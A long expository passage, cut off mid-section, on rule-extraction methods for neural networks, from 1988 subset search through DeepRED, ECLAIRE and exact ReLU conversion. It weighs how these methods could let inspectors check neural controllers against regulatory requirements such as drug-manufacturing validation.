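# Extracting rules from neural networks to check their behaviour against regulation

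## Neural controllers, rules and what validation asks for

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. A training program sets those numbers by fitting the function to examples, so nobody writes down the logic by which the network turns an input into an output. Engineers still use networks where mistakes can have serious consequences. *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (Hailesilassie, 2016) lists industrial process control, power generation, medical diagnosis and vehicle health monitoring among the applications of neural networks. These fields have inspectors and written safety limits, but an inspector who examines a trained network finds only the numbers.

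Rule extraction is an attempt to get round this by producing if-then statements that describe what a trained network does, in the hope that a person can compare them with a regulation. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) dates the first method to 1988 and reviews 89 papers, with a burst of work in the 1990s, a lull, and a revival in recent years.

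### How a small network computes

Most of this work concerns feedforward networks, in which numbers pass through layers of simple units in one direction, from the inputs through one or more hidden layers to the output. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the total. The sigmoid function maps the total into the range from 0 to 1, and the hyperbolic tangent maps it into the range from −1 to 1. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so a network of such units (a ReLU network) is piecewise linear.

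Here is a ReLU network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + 3x₂ − 2)

y = 1.5h₁ − 0.5h₂ + 0.2

For x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the hidden units give 2 and 3, and the output is 3 − 1.5 + 0.2, or 1.7. The network has only six weights and three biases, but its behaviour is already hard to read from them. With x₂ held at 1, moving x₁ from 2 to 2.5 raises the output from 1.7 to 2.95. Moving x₁ from 0 to 0.5 lowers the output from −0.3 to −0.55, because in that range the first hidden unit stays at zero and only the second has any effect. No single weight shows whether a higher x₁ raises the output, because that depends on all the weights together and on which units are active.

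Two hidden units allow at most four patterns of active and inactive units, while fifty allow up to 2⁵⁰, more than a quadrillion, although far fewer can occur when the network has only a few inputs. A printout of the weights therefore describes the network completely but is nearly useless to an inspector. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun also reported that networks succeed in practice but people can hardly understand them, and proposed compact sets of rules as the remedy.

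### The controller in its loop

A neural controller is a trained network whose output sets an action, such as heater power or the position of an aircraft control surface, from measured inputs. In a tablet factory's dryer, for example, sensors measure the air temperature and the moisture left in the granules. The network uses these readings to set the heater power, the heater warms the air, and a few seconds later the sensors supply new readings. This is a feedback loop, because each output changes the measurements the network receives next.

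A requirement is a condition on behaviour that comes from a law, standard, licence or specification. Some requirements concern the controller alone, such as "The heater is off whenever the air is above 70 °C". Anyone who knows what the network puts out for each input can check this. Other requirements concern the whole loop of controller and dryer, such as "The granules never get hotter than 70 °C". This is harder to check because it also depends on how quickly heat reaches the granules and how long the heater stays warm after it switches off. Even a perfect description of the network would not be enough without a description of the dryer.

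### Rules, rule sets and trees

A rule is a statement of the form "if the input meets this condition, the output meets that one". A rule set is a collection of rules meant to describe a network's behaviour. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, define the task as producing a description that people can understand and that classifies cases as the network does. These two goals conflict, to a degree that depends partly on the form of the rules.

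The simplest rules use intervals, such as "if the air temperature is between 60 and 65 °C and the moisture is below 3 per cent, the heater power is at most 20 per cent". Each condition concerns one measurement, as in most written limits, so these rules are easy to compare with a regulation.

A half-space condition combines several measurements in one inequality, as in "if twice the temperature plus the moisture exceeds 130, the power is zero". El Mekkaoui and colleagues call such rules oblique because the boundary is slanted relative to the axes. Oblique rules suit networks well because a single unit can be written as one. In Hailesilassie's version, the output is 1 if the weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Interval rules can only approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase of small boxes, and a close approximation takes many rules. Oblique rules are harder to understand,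 though, because few people have an intuitive sense of what "twice the temperature plus the moisture" means.

An M-of-N rule applies when at least M of its N conditions hold. An example is "if at least two of these three hold: temperature above 65 °C, moisture below 2 per cent, fan speed low, then the power is zero". We can always rewrite such a rule with "and" and "or", but this makes it longer. A two-of-three rule expands into three combinations of conditions, and a five-of-ten rule into 252.

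Fuzzy rules use everyday words, as in "if the temperature is high and the moisture is low, the power is low". A curve defines the degree to which each temperature counts as high, so 66 °C might be high to degree 0.6. These rules are the easiest to read aloud, but comparing them with a limit in degrees Celsius also requires the curves.

A decision tree is one way to write a rule set. The reader starts at the top, answers a question about the input at each fork and ends at a leaf that gives the output. Each path from the top to a leaf is one rule.

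El Mekkaoui and colleagues note that most extraction methods expect discrete inputs and a class as output, and that continuous quantities usually have to be divided into bands. This complicates rule extraction for controllers, which may have to set a continuous quantity such as a heater's power. If the bands are coarse, the rules lose detail that may be needed to check a requirement. For example, if a rule's output band runs from 20 to 40 per cent, we cannot tell from the rule whether the power stays below 25 per cent.

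### What makes a rule set good

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a model agrees with the true answer. Fidelity is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated source, on which the rules agree with the network. The two are easy to confuse, but they can differ. Suppose a network sorts batches into "accept" and "reject" and gets 90 of 100 right, and a rule set agrees with the network on 95 of the 100. The rules' accuracy could be anywhere from 85 to 95 per cent, depending on whether the five disagreements fall on the network's correct decisions or on its mistakes.

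For an inspector who wants to know about the network, fidelity matters more than accuracy. A rule set that corrects the network's mistakes is more accurate but worse evidence, because it hides the faults the inspector is looking for. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) measures fidelity separately from accuracy in its experiments, as agreement with the labels the network assigns. The full rule list in *NN2Rules* (2022) has 100 per cent fidelity by design, so it has exactly the network's accuracy on test data. A shorter selection from the same list is easier to understand but has slightly lower fidelity and accuracy.

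A fidelity figure also applies only to the inputs used to measure it. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) uses the common definition of fidelity, the percentage of test examples on which the tree and the network agree. Fidelity of 98 per cent on last year's production records does not show whether the two agree on readings that never occurred last year, and safety requirements often concern such readings.

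In the extraction literature, consistency usually means that rules from different training sessions classify the test examples alike. Logical consistency is more useful for checking against regulation. A rule set is logically consistent if it never requires incompatible outputs for the same input. If, at 64 °C, one rule requires power below 20 per cent and another requires power above 50 per cent, no controller can obey both, and a check that relies on either rule is worthless.

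A rule set is exhaustive if it determines the output for every possible input. El Mekkaoui and colleagues define a weaker property, completeness, as the share of input examples that the rules cover. Rules can cover every example in a sample and still leave gaps between the examples. An ordinary decision tree avoids both gaps and overlaps because each possible input follows exactly one path to one leaf. The tree can still have low fidelity, meaning that its outputs often differ from the network's.

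Comprehensibility is the least precise of these notions. Researchers usually measure it by the number of rules and the average number of conditions per rule. These counts are convenient, and five short rules are easier to read than five thousand long ones. But the counts describe only the text, and experiments with people are needed to find out whether an inspector who reads the rules would notice a dangerous one.

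### How far a method looks inside

The standard classification of extraction methods comes from *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995), which argued that trained networks might never reach their full potential without some means of explanation. It has five criteria: the form of the rules, how much the method uses the network's internal structure, how well it carries over to other networks and training methods, the quality of the rules, and the computing effort. *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) ranks the second criterion as the most important because it determines an algorithm's approach.

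Decompositional extraction examines the network's weights and units to find rules for each hidden and output unit, then combines these into rules that run from input to output. Pedagogical extraction treats the network as a black box and learns rules from pairs of chosen inputs and the network's outputs. Eclectic methods mix the two, using some knowledge of the internals to help a rule-learning algorithm.

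A pedagogical method works on networks of any depth, and Hailesilassie judges it better on computing time, but it relies only on the network's responses to the inputs that someone thought to try. A decompositional method analyses the whole function, so it can in principle account for every input, but it is laborious and often works on only one kind of network. Only one of the 14 algorithms in Hailesilassie's review was designed for deep networks, meaning those with more than two hidden layers. In 2023, El Mekkaoui and colleagues still found that most methods suit shallow networks. This is less of a problem for controllers with a few sensors than for tasks such as image recognition.

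### Verification and validation

An inspector could use good extracted rules for two tasks that engineers distinguish, verification and validation. Verification shows that a system meets its stated requirements, while validation shows that it is fit for its intended use. In *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, a NASA report written for networks in flight control, Mackall, Nelson and Schumman (2002) summarise verification as "Build the Product Right" and validation as "Build the Right Product". For example, a dryer controller that never exceeds its written limit of 70 °C passes verification for that requirement. If the drug in the granules already breaks down at 60 °C, the written limit is wrong, and only validation would reveal the error.

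The NASA report lists checks for verifying and validating a network. For verification, engineers confirm that the training data cover the relevant parameters and ranges, that the outputs stay within acceptable ranges, and that loading the weights into the aircraft does not alter them. For validation, they test failures and worst-case timing and have a pilot fly the system. Mackall and colleagues also warn that a low average error, which can hide a single bad region, does not mean that training was adequate over the whole range of operation.

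"Validated" has a more formal meaning in drug manufacturing, where validation falls under good manufacturing practice (GMP), the binding quality rules for making medicines. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2154* (2025), which covers active substances for veterinary medicines, defines validation as demonstrating that a method or process is "suitable for its intended use". The European Medicines Agency's definition of process validation, reproduced in PDA's *Glossary Terms (Simple List)*, also requires documented evidence.

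Validation under the European Commission's *Annex 15* (2015) follows a fixed, documented order. The manufacturer writes a protocol that names the critical parameters and the acceptance criteria, runs the tests, records and investigates every failure as a deviation, and reports the results against the criteria. Three consecutive batches under routine conditions can be enough to validate a traditional process. The manufacturer may no longer validate a process retrospectively. Terminology varies a little. PIC/S's *Recommendations on Qualification and Validation* (2026), guidance from an international scheme of medicines inspectorates, reserves "validation" for processes, cleaning and test methods and uses "qualification" for equipment. Computerised systems have their own annex.

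These definitions do not require a mechanism that people can read, and a manufacturer can satisfy them with good, properly recorded results. *Annex 15* does call for the underlying process knowledge to be available where a mathematical model helps to confirm the control strategy. This is a step towards requiring an explanation of why the model works, but *Annex 15* does not call for rules.

### Fixed networks and networks that learn in use

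Extracting and validating rules is much easier when a network's weights are fixed. Mackall and colleagues separate pre-trained networks, whose weights no longer change after training, from online-learning networks, which adapt during operation. They find pre-trained networks easier to verify, because engineers can compute their expected output within an acceptable margin of error. A fixed feedforward network also has no memory, so the same readings always produce the same output and one rule set can describe it permanently.

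When a network keeps learning in use, extracted rules, test results and proofs describe only the weights it had when they were produced, and may no longer hold after an update. Such a network can still be useful, for instance to compensate for a stuck rudder in flight. *Annex 15* requires manufacturers to document planned changes that may affect quality and assess their impact on the validated status. It is hard to see how anyone could do that for a controller that changes itself every few minutes. The draft of PIC/S's *Annex 22*, on artificial intelligence, would exclude continuously learning models from critical GMP uses.

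### Four answers to the opaque network

Inspectors can extract rules from a fixed network that nobody can read and check them against the requirements, which is one of four main ways to proceed. Hailesilassie lists verification and validation among the uses of extracted rules, and *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) says they show whether a network's overall logic is as expected. Extracting the rules and checking them are separate steps, and success in the first does not guarantee success in the second. In *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving*, Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues (2022) survey knowledge extraction and conformity checking as different fields.

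Medicines regulators tend to favour testing and monitoring. The manufacturer runs the network on independent data, compares the results with criteria set in advance, and continues to monitor the network in operation. Another group of researchers tries to prove that the network itself meets requirements for every input in a given range, without extracting rules first. Some engineers would instead use readable rules as the controller. The network may still serve to produce those rules, and *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* already scores its extracted rules as standalone models too. Once the rules run the dryer, how well they dry the granules matters far more than their fidelity to the old network.

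## Reading rules out of a network's weights

Decompositional extraction grew out of programs that gave medical advice. The expert systems of the 1980s used if-then rules that specialists wrote by hand. In 1988 Gallant proposed using a network trained on examples as the knowledge base instead. This saves the specialists' time, but the program's advice comes without reasons unless someone can extract them from the weights. Hayashi (2019), in *The Right Direction Needed to Develop White-Box Deep Learning*, credits the idea of extracting them to Gallant and to Saito and Nakano, who published in the same year. Fu's KT algorithm followed in the 1990s. El Mekkaoui and colleagues put KT in the same family as Gallant's system, MACIE. Both search for combinations of inputs that are enough to switch on a single unit.

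### Subset search on one unit

Suppose a unit has five yes-or-no inputs, A to E, with weights 4.1, 3.9, 4.0, 4.0 and 0.2. It switches on when the weights of the inputs that are present add up to at least 10. A subset search tries single inputs first, and none reaches 10. It then tries pairs, but the best ones (A with C or D) reach only 8.1. Any three of A, B, C and D add up to at least 11.9, so the search writes four rules, the first being "if A, B and C are present, the unit is on". Triples that include E fail. Every larger set contains one of the four successful triples, so the search discards it as redundant.

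Negative weights complicate this a little, because a rule has to hold whatever the values of the inputs it leaves out. If the unit had a sixth input, F, with a weight of −3, then A, B and C would no longer be enough, since F could reduce their total from 12 to 9. The rule would need the extra condition "and F is absent".

Searching for these rules can take a lot of computation, because a unit with n yes-or-no inputs has 2ⁿ possible input patterns. That is 32 for five inputs, about a million for twenty, and about 8 × 10²⁵ for 86, the number in an example below. El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe two common shortcuts, which are to limit the number of conditions per rule and to search only combinations that occur in the data. Both can miss rules. A limit of two conditions would leave the unit above with no rules at all, and searching only past data skips combinations that have not occurred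 yet.

Even if the search were instant, the set of rules it produces could be enormous. For example, a unit that switches on when at least ten of its twenty equally weighted inputs are present needs 184,756 separate rules.

Subset search also treats every incoming signal as fully on or off. Sensor readings and sigmoid units take values in between, so someone has to round them first or make the activation function steeper. The rules then describe the modified network, which may behave differently from the original.

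### M-of-N: counting instead of listing

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, produced shorter rule sets by writing M-of-N rules directly. They built their networks from an expert's rules, refined those rules through training, and aimed to extract the refined versions.

The method first groups weights of similar size. In the unit above, 4.1, 3.9, 4.0 and 4.0 form one group and 0.2 forms another. It then replaces each weight with its group's average, which gives 4.0 for A to D and 0.2 for E. Next it drops any group that cannot affect the result. The large weights can add up to 0, 4, 8, 12 or 16, and adding 0.2 never moves any of these totals past the threshold of 10, so the method drops E. Three of the remaining weights add up to 12, which is above the threshold, and two add up to only 8, so the rule is "the unit is on if at least three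 of A, B, C and D are present".

We can check this against the original weights. Any three of the large weights add up to at least 11.9, and any two of them plus the small one add up to at most 8.3. The one-line rule that replaced the four lines is therefore exact.

The rule is exact only because the threshold is far from both totals. If the threshold were 8.05, the averaged weights would give the rule "at least three of the four, or two of the four together with E", but the real unit would also switch on for A and C alone, and for A and D alone, because 4.1 + 4.0 is 8.1. Averaging would therefore make the rule wrong on two of the 32 possible inputs, a fidelity of about 94 per cent. Anyone who uses the method for an inspection should repeat the check with the original weights, which takes little computation for a single unit.

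### NeuroRule: prune first, then extract

Trained networks rarely have weights that fall into such neat groups. In *NeuroRule*, Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995) therefore simplified the network before reading rules from it. Their worked example uses 1,000 invented people with nine attributes, such as age, salary and education. A person belongs to Group A if they are under 40 with a salary of 50,000 to 100,000, aged 40 to 59 with a salary of 75,000 to 125,000, or 60 or over with a salary of 25,000 to 75,000. The procedure has six steps.

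1. Train the network. The example has 86 yes-or-no inputs, each standing for a band or category, and four hidden units. A penalty on the weights pushes unneeded ones towards zero.
2. Prune it. The program removes weak links, retrains, and repeats this for as long as accuracy stays above 90 per cent. Of 386 links (by the paper's count), 17 survive, along with three hidden units.
3. Discretise the hidden activations. The program sorts each hidden unit's outputs into a few clusters, replaces them with the cluster averages and checks that accuracy holds up. The three units end up with three, two and three possible values.
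4. Write the output rules. There are only 18 combinations of hidden values, so the program can compute the output for each. Three rules cover Group A, one of them being "if unit 2 is at 0 and unit 3 is at −1, then Group A".
5. Write the hidden-unit rules. For each hidden value that appears in step 4, the program finds the inputs that produce it.
6. Merge the two sets by substitution and delete impossible rules. One merged rule in the example required an age both under 40 and over 60.

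NeuroRule produces four rules for Group A and assigns all other cases to Group B. Lu and colleagues report that these rules match the definition behind the data. C4.5, a standard program for learning decision trees and rules, needed eight rules for Group A on the same data. If a hidden unit still has too many inputs after pruning, NeuroRule trains a small extra network to imitate that unit and extracts rules from the extra network.

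The pruning test in step 2 relies on a bound on how much deleting a link can change the network's output. Inputs are 0 or 1 and the slope of the hyperbolic tangent never exceeds 1, so deleting an input link of weight w changes the hidden unit's output by at most |w|. If the link from that unit to the output has weight v, the network's output changes by at most |vw|/4, because the slope of the sigmoid never exceeds 1/4. If every output was within η₁ of its target and |vw| is at most 4η₂, the error after the deletion is at most η₁ + η₂. The classification stays the same if this sum is below 0.5. The bound covers only a single deletion, and only training examples that the network already classified correctly, so the program retrains and checks again.

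These rules describe the pruned network. Lu and colleagues state that the network was more accurate before pruning, so the two versions behave differently. A factory that wants to rely on the rules has to install the pruned version.

### Proving a rule with intervals

Thrun's method reverses the order of work by starting with a proposed rule and trying to prove that the network obeys it, with the original weights and without rounding. It uses validity interval analysis, which gives each unit an interval that must contain its activation and then narrows the intervals step by step. To prove a rule, we assume that it fails somewhere and look for a contradiction.

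The small ReLU network from the first section can show this, although Thrun's networks used sigmoid units. It computes h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + 3x₂ − 2) and y = 1.5h₁ − 0.5h₂ + 0.2. The proposed rule is "if x₁ is between 2 and 3 and x₂ is between 0 and 1, then y is above 1.5".

The forward phase carries the input intervals towards the output. In this box h₁ lies between 2 and 5, and h₂ between 0 and 4. The output is therefore at least 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 = 1.2, which is not enough to prove the rule.

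The backward phase starts by assuming that y is at most 1.5 somewhere in the box. This requires 1.5h₁ to be at most 1.3 + 0.5h₂. Since h₂ is at most 4, h₁ can be at most 2.2, and since h₁ is at least 2, h₂ must be at least 3.4. In terms of the inputs, 2x₁ − x₂ is at most 3.2 and x₁ + 3x₂ is at least 5.4. Since x₂ is at most 1, the first bound means that x₁ is at most 2.1, so x₁ + 3x₂ cannot exceed 5.1, which contradicts the second bound. The assumption is therefore false, and the rule holds at every point in the box.

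In larger networks, Thrun finds each bound by linear programming, which maximises or minimises a linear expression under linear constraints. The intervals never widen, so the process converges. If no contradiction turns up, the rule may still be true. Thrun notes that correct rules can go undetected because the linear programs treat each layer separately, which leaves the intervals wider than necessary. Refuting a rule requires a counterexample or a proof that the whole box belongs to the opposite class.

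Thrun tried the method on a network that had learned from 8,192 examples how the joint angles of a five-joint robot arm determine the position of its tip. Some angles would drive the tip into the table under the arm, and the rules had to separate safe settings from unsafe ones. The program picked a random setting that no rule covered yet, treated it as a tiny box, and enlarged the box as long as the analysis could prove that everything inside belonged to one class. Some rules were surprisingly general. One classifies the arm as safe whenever the second joint is at 90.5° or less and the third at 27.3° or less, and it covers 17.1 per cent of all settings by volume.

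Coverage then grew slowly. On average, the first ten rules covered 30.2 per cent of the settings, the first hundred 47.8 per cent, the first thousand 61.6 per cent and the first ten thousand 84.4 per cent. The uncovered settings lie mostly near the boundary between safe and unsafe, because no finite number of boxes can fill a curved region completely. An inspector will care most about these settings, since they bring the tip close to the table. The proofs also concern the network's estimate of the tip's position, so an error in its model of the arm carries over into the proved rules. Thrun doubted that anyone would ever find a way to turn arbitrary networks into rules that are both compact and accurate.

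### DeepRED and ECLAIRE: deep networks layer by layer

*DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) extends an earlier method for networks with one hidden layer to networks with several. It starts at the output and uses C4.5 to learn a decision tree that predicts the network's class from the activations in the last hidden layer. A path through this tree might give the rule "if h₂ is above 0.5 and h₁ is at most 0.6, then class 1". For each condition in these rules, such as h₂ being above 0.5, DeepRED learns another tree that predicts whether the condition holds from the activations in the layer below. It repeats this for each layer until it reaches the inputs. It then merges the rules from all the layers by substitution, as NeuroRule does, and deletes contradictory rules and redundant conditions.

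Merging the rules can produce too many to process. If a rule has five conditions and each condition has ten alternative explanations in the layer below, substitution turns it into as many as 100,000 rules. The number multiplies again at the next layer. Zilke and colleagues ran 141 extractions on five networks, with limits of 24 hours and about 10 gigabytes of memory, and about 46 per cent hit one of the limits. On a network that recognised handwritten digits, only four of 21 runs finished, all of them after the inputs had been pruned.

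DeepRED's best result came from a hand-built network for eight-input parity, a function that is 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Tree learners do badly on parity because no single input helps predict the output. Given 150 of the 256 possible inputs, DeepRED recovered rules that matched the network perfectly, while C4.5, trained only on the network's outputs, never did better than chance. The matching rule set had 1,024 conditions because parity needs 128 rules of eight conditions each. On two artificial problems with five inputs, DeepRED beat C4.5 on one and clearly lost on the other, which a simple tree could describe. More data sometimes lowered DeepRED's fidelity to the network, which Zilke and colleagues could not explain.

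ECLAIRE, from *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, avoids the multiplication. For every hidden layer, it learns rules that predict the network's final answer from that layer's activations. It then treats the whole "if" part of each rule as a single yes-or-no condition and learns rules that predict from the original inputs whether the condition holds. If one rule produces ten input rules and another twenty, the total is thirty. DeepRED's running time can grow exponentially. With C5.0, the successor to C4.5, as the rule learner, ECLAIRE's running time grows in proportion to the number of layers and to the cube of the number of examples, so twice the data can take eight times as long.

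The ECLAIRE experiments, run on a 2016 laptop, compared the method with an improved version of DeepRED and with a pedagogical baseline, in which C5.0 learns only from the inputs and the network's predictions. The table gives average fidelity, number of rules and running time.

| Task | DeepRED (improved) | ECLAIRE | C5.0 on the network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, artificial | 88.1%, 9,150 rules, 391 s | 91.4%, 87 rules, 4 s | 53.0%, 1 rule, 0.2 s |
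| Breast cancer, subtype by antibody staining | 92.3%, 4,141 rules, 329 s | 94.7%, 48 rules, 61 s | 93.0%, 22 rules, 21 s |
| Breast cancer, tumour type | 89.3%, 599 rules, 523 s | 89.4%, 30 rules, 54 s | 89.3%, 13 rules, 17 s |
| Particle physics, MAGIC | 81.0%, 5,143 rules, 708 s | 87.4%, 396 rules, 58 s | 85.4%, 58 rules, 3 s |
| Particle physics, MiniBooNE | 86.4%, 263 rules, 3,983 s | 94.6%, 1,485 rules, 2,931 s | 94.1%, 151 rules, 87 s |
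| Letter recognition | 4.1%, 16,203 rules, 2,849 s | 55.7%, 1,219 rules, 473 s | 60.3%, 468 rules, 5 s |

ECLAIRE is clearly the better of the two decompositional methods, but it compares much less well with the method in the last column. On the four medical and physics tasks, looking inside the network raises fidelity by 0.1 to 2 percentage points but produces two to ten times as many rules. It does worse on letter recognition. The tumour-type results are little help in judging any of the methods, because 91.3 per cent of the samples belong to one class, and a rule that always predicted this class would be more accurate than any of the three rule sets.

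ECLAIRE has a large advantage only on XOR, where the answer depends on whether exactly one of two inputs is above a half, and eight further inputs are noise. As with parity, neither input helps by itself, so C5.0 finds no useful split and stops. The network's hidden layers have already combined the two inputs, and ECLAIRE can extract the combination from there. There is therefore a good reason to use a decompositional method for a controller whose output depends on such interactions between sensors, but these figures give only weak support for using one otherwise.

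Another drawback of ECLAIRE is that checking its rules against a regulation means checking their combined result, not just each rule separately. Several rules can apply to the same input and disagree, in which case the method takes a majority vote. Where no rule applies, it gives a default answer. An inspector might be reassured by the rule "if the air is above 70 °C, the heater is off", but two other rules could outvote it at 72 °C.

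Both methods record activations inside the network for a sample of inputs and fit trees to the recordings. They don't analyse the weights, so they give no guarantee for inputs unlike those in the sample. In this respect they are closer to pedagogical extraction than to Thrun's proofs.

### Binary units and image rules

Rules are easier to extract when hidden units take few distinct values, and a network can be trained so that they do. In *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz retrained deep networks this way, pushing activations towards two extremes and pruning weights. As with NeuroRule, the extracted rules then describe the retrained network rather than the original.

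In *Rule Extraction From Binary Neural Networks With Convolutional Rules for Model Validation*, Burkhardt, Brugger and colleagues (2021) extracted rules from binary networks, whose units output only one of two values. A unit with binary inputs and a binary output has a finite truth table, so a logical formula can describe it exactly. The networks are convolutional, which means they process images by sliding small filters across them and applying the same weights at every position.

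This sliding keeps the rules short, because a 3 × 3 filter covers only nine of the 784 pixels in a 28 × 28 image at a time. A convolutional rule refers to pixels by their position within the filter, as in "the middle-right pixel is white and the bottom-middle one is black", and applies wherever the filter is placed. The method learns one formula per filter and then one for the final layer. Pooling layers output a 1 if any value in a small patch is 1. This is a logical "or", so the method doesn't need to learn formulas for them.

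In practice Burkhardt and colleagues use a randomised search for formulas with at most 40 alternatives instead of writing out the truth tables, so the rules are again approximate. They also have to convert greyscale and colour images to black-and-white dots first. On three standard image collections (handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs), the layer-by-layer rules agreed with the network more often than rules learned only from its outputs, and the advantage was largest on the photographs. The layer-by-layer rules were still less accurate than the network on all three. Burkhardt and colleagues concede that on realistic data the formulas are too large for people to inspect, but think they are useful because automatic logic solvers can check them.

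Other work on the digits shows that the kind of network greatly affects the rules. Hayashi cites a method that extracted rules with 784 conditions each, one per pixel, from deep belief networks, which learn one layer at a time. Another method, for networks with discretised units, used 65 rules with an average of 11.1 conditions and still classified 97.16 per cent of the test images correctly.

### Exact conversion of a ReLU network

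For a ReLU network, exact rules always exist, and writing them down needs no data. Once we fix which hidden units are active, the rest of the calculation is a linear formula. The small network above has two hidden units and therefore four cases:

If 2x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ 2, then y = 0.2.

If 2x₁ − x₂ > 1 and x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ 2, then y = 3x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 1.3.

If 2x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ + 3x₂ > 2, then y = −0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ + 1.2.

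If 2x₁ − x₂ > 1 and x₁ + 3x₂ > 2, then y = 2.5x₁ − 3x₂ − 0.3.

These four rules are consistent and exhaustive, and they agree with the network on every input. They also form a decision tree that tests whether 2x₁ − x₂ exceeds 1, then whether x₁ + 3x₂ exceeds 2, and then applies the matching formula. The rules make it easy to check a requirement. Suppose y must stay below 5 while both inputs are between 0 and 2. A linear formula takes its largest value at a corner of its region, and comparing the corners gives a maximum of 4.7, at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, so the requirement holds.

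In a deeper network, the tree continues with tests on the units in later layers. The linear formulas for the second-layer units differ between regions, so each branch has its own tests for those units. The tree omits branches that no input can reach.

The difficulty is that the number of regions can grow quickly with the number of inputs. In a network with one hidden layer and two inputs, each unit divides the plane along a straight line, so n units produce at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions. Fifty units give at most 1,276, which a computer handles easily. With d inputs, the maximum is the sum of the binomial coefficients "n choose i" for i from 0 to d, which is about 13 billion for fifty units and ten inputs.

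Depth can make the number of straight pieces grow exponentially, even with a single input. Two ReLU units can compute a tent shape, which rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 as the input reaches 1. Feeding one tent into another produces two peaks made of four straight pieces, and each further tent doubles the number of pieces. Ten tents in a row use only 20 hidden units and make 1,024 pieces. These are worst cases. A trained controller with three sensors may have far fewer pieces than its maximum, but nobody can tell from the size of the network alone. Hayashi, writing about medical imaging, argues that the large trees produced by converting deep networks are no more interpretable to a radiologist than the networks were.

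A network with smooth activation functions can be approximated by one made of straight pieces. Setiono, Leow and Thong, in *Opening the Neural Network Blackbox*, replace each hyperbolic tangent curve with three line segments, so a network with H hidden units has at most 3ᴴ regions. Their method, REFANN, is one of the few designed for continuous outputs, which makes it more relevant to controllers than most. In one example, predicting the performance of computer processors, pruning reduced eight hidden units to one, and two rules were enough. The rules had a mean absolute error of 13.0, compared with 11.5 for the pruned network and 35.4 for ordinary linear regression.

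We can also calculate an upper bound on the error from REFANN's approximation. Over the range of values seen in training, the line segments are never more than about 0.24 away from the curve. Multiplying this distance by the size of each hidden unit's output weight and adding the results bounds the difference between the rules' output and the network's. Setiono and colleagues report average errors instead, but the upper bound would be more useful to an inspector. The bound no longer applies after their optional last step, which uses C4.5 to replace the slanted boundaries with more readable interval conditions.

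### Work from 2025 and 2026

DeepRED and ECLAIRE remain the reference points for ordinary deep networks, despite more recent methods. *Bern2Edge* (2026), a system for running networks on small devices, still presents them as the main examples of decompositional extraction. Bern2Edge itself changes the network by using flexible curves (Bernstein polynomials) as activation functions. Training adjusts the shapes of these curves, and the system derives candidate rules from the final shapes.

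*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) goes further in the same direction by using units that correspond to operations in a logic with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. If every unit meets a stated condition, the extracted formula is exactly equivalent to the network. Otherwise, the formula is an approximation, and the method measures how close it is. The paper says older methods always leave a gap in fidelity. This is a fair description of DeepRED and ECLAIRE but not of every older method, since an M-of-N rule can describe a threshold unit exactly and linear regions describe any ReLU network exactly.

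Other work keeps ordinary networks and returns to Thrun's idea of proposing a rule and then proving it. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) states the general problem as checking whether every input with one property leads to an output with another. The tool *Prophecy* (2025) uses decision trees to find such rules and can pass them to Marabou, a program that tries to prove properties of networks. Prophecy's conditions concern the network's own units, as in "if units 3 and 7 are on and unit 12 is off, the answer is reject". This form suits Marabou, but an inspector checking a temperature limit would still have to find out which temperatures switch unit 7 on.

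*NeuroRule* (2026), which shares only its name with the method of Lu and colleagues, evolves a population of rule sets until they imitate the network well. For future work, it proposes testing how much the results depend on a network's depth and activation functions, and developing rules for robotics and control that give probabilities for a range of actions.

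## Learning rules from a network's answers

Pedagogical methods, like the C5.0 baseline in the ECLAIRE comparison, fit rules using only the network's answers. They treat the network as an oracle, meaning that they count its answer to every query as correct.

Querying a network takes little compute. A factory may have only 300 records of a rare fault, but it can run the network on a million invented readings. Choosing the readings is harder. Ten sensors with ten bands each allow ten billion combinations, so a method can try only a tiny share and has to extrapolate to the rest.

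### Trepan

Trepan, the method Craven and Shavlik presented in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, grows a decision tree from the top down, much as C4.5 does, but it can also query the network for more data whenever it runs short. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) gives the details of the sampling.

Trepan starts by replacing the true class of each training example with the class that the network assigns. If the network wrongly accepts a batch of tablets, the decision tree that Trepan builds should accept it too.

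Trepan then models how the inputs are distributed. For a feature with a few possible values, it counts how often each occurs. For a continuous feature such as temperature, it places a small bell curve over every recorded value and averages the curves. Trepan can build a new model at each node of the tree from the training examples that reach it, because batches above 65 °C, for example, may differ in moisture from batches in general. But few examples reach the lower nodes, so Trepan keeps the model from higher in the tree unless a statistical test finds that the new one differs significantly.

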